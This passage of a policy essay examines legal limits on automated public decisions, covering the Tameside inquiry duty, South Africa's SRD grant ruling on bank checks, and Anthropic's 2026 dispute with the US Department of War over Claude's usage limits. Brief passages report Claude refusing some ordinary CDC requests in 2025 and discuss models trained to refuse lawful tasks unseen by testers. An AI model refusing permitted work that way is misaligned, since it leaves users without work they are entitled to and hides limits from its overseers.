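British judges have a doctrine that could apply even where an official makes the decision. It comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary, who lost the case, had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably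 satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on an AI system. If the system materially influences a decision, the official should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system's output.

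In Leila's case, Lord Diplock's first question concerns the target variable. The legal test is whether her household is in serious hardship, but the score predicts whether she will miss a payment. An official who treats the two as the same has arguably asked the wrong question. The second question concerns reliability. The official, or the agency on the official's behalf, ought to know how often people with a score of 38 turn out to need help.

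The duty is weaker than it sounds, because courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to investigate and step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Paul Craig, a legal scholar whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. He may be right in principle, but Leila would have to go to court over one winter's heating to benefit from the test.

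A caseworker with a full day of files can't investigate a model, so the authority would have to do it once and give its staff a short account of what the score means and where it fails. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for not investigating. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The supplier had refused to share its training data, but the court held that this did not release the force from its duty. That duty came from equality law, but the same reasoning would fit Huq's argument well.

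### A court examines the definition of income

A South African court has gone much further into the design of a system. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020 as pandemic relief, pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with "insufficient means". The social security agency compares applicants with government databases and checks their bank accounts automatically. It refuses the grant to applicants if more than R624 comes into their account in a month.

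In a hypothetical case, Sipho earns R400 from odd jobs, and his sister sends him R300 to buy shoes for her son. The bank check counts all R700 as income, so he gets nothing. Having an official make the final decision would not help him if she had to use the same definition of income.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. Twala (2025) ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so Sipho's income would be R400 and he would qualify. He struck down the bank checks and the database checks. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stay on them long after they stop studying or claiming unemployment insurance. He also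 rejected the rule that barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, which the government no longer defended.

Twala also ruled on the R624 eligibility threshold. It was originally linked to the food poverty line, but by 2023 that line was R760 and the government could not explain the gap. Twala found the threshold irrational but did not set a new one. He ordered the minister for social development to produce a plan within four months that took account of inflation and poverty measures. The finance minister had to agree on the money but could not dictate the eligibility rules to keep people off the grant. It was sensible for the court to specify what the threshold must take into account and leave the amount to a politician who has to defend it.

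His ruling is less convincing about motive. Twala concluded that the government used the checks to save money by excluding people who qualified. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter rules took effect in April 2022, but those rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Nobody can tell from those figures how much of the fall the automated checks caused. The applicants had also proposed a milder remedy, in which the agency would ignore the results of the bank checks until it fixed specific faults, such as counting money twice when it moves within a household. That might have served everyone better than removing the checks, because a means test needs some way to verify what people declare. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that automated decisions are not inherently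 unlawful but need to be monitored for compliance with the constitution.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would bring "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). He is right about the scale, since checking everyone each month would take roughly 8,000 full-time staff at five minutes a file. But correcting the definition of income doesn't require a person to read every file. Software could count only deposits that recur over several months, and officials could handle the disputes.

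*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants told the court the database checks had a 33% error rate and 99% of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of the case. If they are roughly right, the low success rate of appeals is not evidence that the original refusals were correct, because the rules under challenge stopped people from proving that the records were wrong.

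The Treasury's lawyer warned that the High Court's order could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, and said judges should not direct how the government spends money. The applicants replied that they wanted gradual increases and that the Treasury had presented the highest possible costs.

The judges had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has delayed its plan for permanent income support until they rule, and officials say they will have to revise it if the court strikes down the grant rules. About 8 million people receive the grant, and at the time of the hearing the agency was still checking bank accounts every month against the R624 limit.

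## Who sets the absolute limits: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Germany's parliament and South Africa's courts can set limits that a government agency must obey. In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, tried to set two limits on the US Department of Defense. It would not let the department use its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a security risk.

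### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agree on. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's rules for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited the two uses in dispute.

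In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them and kept those two. In January 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. That month an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to media reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

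On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department that kind of access.

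The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

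### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts.

| | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious interference or other subversion | A longer list, including "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
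| Final ruling | 27 August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1 |

AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the government's measures in March, and that the administration removed its labels from Anthropic. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges compared a contained financial risk to one company with the risk of managing the military's AI supply during a war.

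Much of the difference between the final rulings comes from the wording of the two laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower law. It held that the government need not show a bad motive under the 2018 act, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", listed beside words such as "sabotage", implies deception, and that a company openly enforcing its terms is not being deceptive. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

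The courts disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the appeals court found that it had acted because of the contract. In the passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority points out that the department kept working with Anthropic through two years of public advocacy and acted only when negotiations collapsed. This is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but it doesn't explain why the government's response went so far beyond the contract. However, the appeals court was reviewing only the department's own supply chain, while Lin was also reviewing the orders to other agencies and to contractors.

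Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably agree, but by 20 November it had not decided, and the exclusion remained in force. Lin's order would not oblige the department to take Claude back, because it leaves the military free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. The courts still have to settle whether a company that refuses a use can lose more than the contract.

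### Where a limit can sit

The dispute involves limits of several kinds, and they behave very differently.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Who can see it | What happens in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Anyone, though officials may keep their legal interpretations secret | Officials interpret it, and a court may correct them later |
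| Department directive | The department's leaders | Anyone, if the department publishes it | The leaders interpret, waive or revise it |
| Contract | Both parties together | The parties, and others only if someone publishes it | The parties negotiate, or the customer goes ahead and risks a claim for breach |
| Training | The developer, by training a new model | Nobody directly, though testers can infer it from the model's behaviour | The model complies or refuses, and perhaps nobody chose which |

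Anthropic's two limits were in the contract. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous drone, the company would not have known unless somebody told it.

Still, contracts do bind organisations that keep their promises, and the department's lawyers would have had to tell commanders that some lawful missions were off limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Commanders would not want to phone a software company during an attack, but the call was a concession, because without it the department could not have got an exception at all.

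When the department had to justify the designation, it cited limits trained into Claude. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for this in the record. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

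The appeals court replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will want newer models, which Anthropic will also have trained. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had already suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

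Both courts are right about the technology. The installed model doesn't change, but a customer who wants a better one depends on the supplier to train it. Testing reduces that dependence but doesn't end it, because testers find only the refusals they think to look for. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. There is no evidence in the record that anyone meant to obstruct the agency, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix.

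Requiring companies to allow "all lawful uses" would do little to reduce this risk. A company can sign the clause and still train a model that refuses certain tasks, on purpose or by accident. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The department could manage the risk better by testing each new version from every supplier on the same set of lawful military tasks and recording which ones it refuses.

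### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

Amodei's limit on weapons matters because the law doesn't already require a person to approve every attack. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

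The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that its use would comply with the law of war. Some systems, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, don't need this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it when the military need is urgent.

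Suppose a commander sends twenty drones over a desert for two hours, programmed to destroy any rocket launcher they recognise. No one approves the individual strikes. The commander used judgement in choosing the place, time and kind of target, and the reviewers might well consider that enough. The mission could then be lawful, but it would break Anthropic's terms.

The directive is also easier to change than a statute. Under a law passed in December 2023, the department must tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't need permission. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" because it trusts the current directive has therefore also agreed in advance to any lawful use that a replacement allows.

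### The case for leaving it to government

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The serious argument behind the insult is that voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and courts can stop an unlawful programme, but none of them chose Amodei. Shareholders and customers can also influence him in ways that the public can't. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the point more calmly in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

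A supplier's extra limits also affect only lawful uses, so they remove options that elected institutions have chosen to leave open. Somebody then has to interpret those limits and decide, for example, whether "mass surveillance" covers a search of a million phone records after a terrorist attack. If ten suppliers each had their own definition, an officer using software from all of them would have to follow ten sets of rules besides the law.

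Much of what went wrong at the Department of Veterans Affairs supports this argument, because an engineer there decided which services veterans needed although nobody had given him that authority. But the engineer was making choices for a public agency, whereas Anthropic was declining to sell to one and had repeatedly offered to help the Department of Defense move to another supplier. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors to choose from, which makes it hard to see the refusal as a veto.

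### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, it said that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake kills people. That is a technical judgement, which the developer is unusually well placed to make and which the department could have checked with its own tests. A later model might be reliable enough, and Anthropic would then need a moral argument to keep the limit.

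Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully buys records of where ten million phones have been. If an analyst needs ten minutes to work out one owner's habits, friends and place of worship, the whole set would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly a thousand people working for a year. Hardly any agency would do that, but a language model could finish in days. The cost of labour used to protect people's privacy, so legislators had less reason to restrict this kind of analysis.

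One could reply that legislators should write the missing law now. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. This could be proof that the gap is real or a democratic decision to leave it open. I think the first reading is fairer for most people's data, because the lack of a Senate vote is weak evidence of what the public wants. Either way, a contract with Anthropic would close the gap only for Claude.

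Anthropic also claims the right to turn down work, which most businesses take for granted. Henderson wrote that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the ruling stands, it may backfire on the department, because a company afraid to refuse openly has more reason to build its limits quietly into the model, where the government will find them hardest to see.

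### Another president, another supplier

It is easy to judge this dispute by whether one prefers Trump or Amodei. Changing the people involved is a better test.

Suppose a later president, whose lawyers interpret the law very broadly, tells the department to buy location records and list everyone who attended protests in three or more cities. Her lawyers approve, and a court may take years to rule that they were wrong. Every supplier that accepted "all lawful uses" has already promised to help, whereas Anthropic could object under its own terms, and so could an official who knew what the contract said. Anyone who trusts the present government with the broader clause has to trust this later president's government with it too.

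Now suppose Congress debates autonomous weapons for a year, then votes to let aircraft attack an invading fleet if jamming cuts the aircraft off from their operators. Anthropic's contract would still forbid using Claude for this. The department's argument is much stronger here than in the first example, because elected representatives have considered this exact use and approved it.

The supplier or its owner can also change. If the department replaces Anthropic with a company that accepts any terms, both limits disappear immediately, although no law has changed. Or a new owner might buy a willing supplier and refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally because he dislikes that country. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse on principle must also defend his. How much harm he does depends on the alternatives available to the department. It would lose some weeks if five comparable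 models were on sale, but if his were the only one good enough, he would be making foreign policy.

A supplier should be free to refuse a use if it does so openly and before signing the contract, and the government should respond by buying from another supplier. But the public can't rely on such refusals for protection. A limit that must hold under a bad government and after a change of supplier should be written into law, as the EU did when it banned certain civilian uses in its AI Act.

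### What rivals and legislators did

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's announcement, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which suggests a technical limit rather than a contractual one. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater". He was not neutral about a competitor, but his complaint raises the right question of who can change such a layer and who can check that it works. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

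Google's staff had raised the same question earlier. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI project, and asked for a policy that the company would never build "warfare technology", according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google let the contract lapse and in 2018 promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. No legislature voted on either decision, and people who had relied on the promise had no way to enforce it.

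Members of Congress have tried to put some limits into law. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 would have prohibited federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed, but it shows that a legislature can write an absolute limit in one sentence, without a supplier asking for it first.
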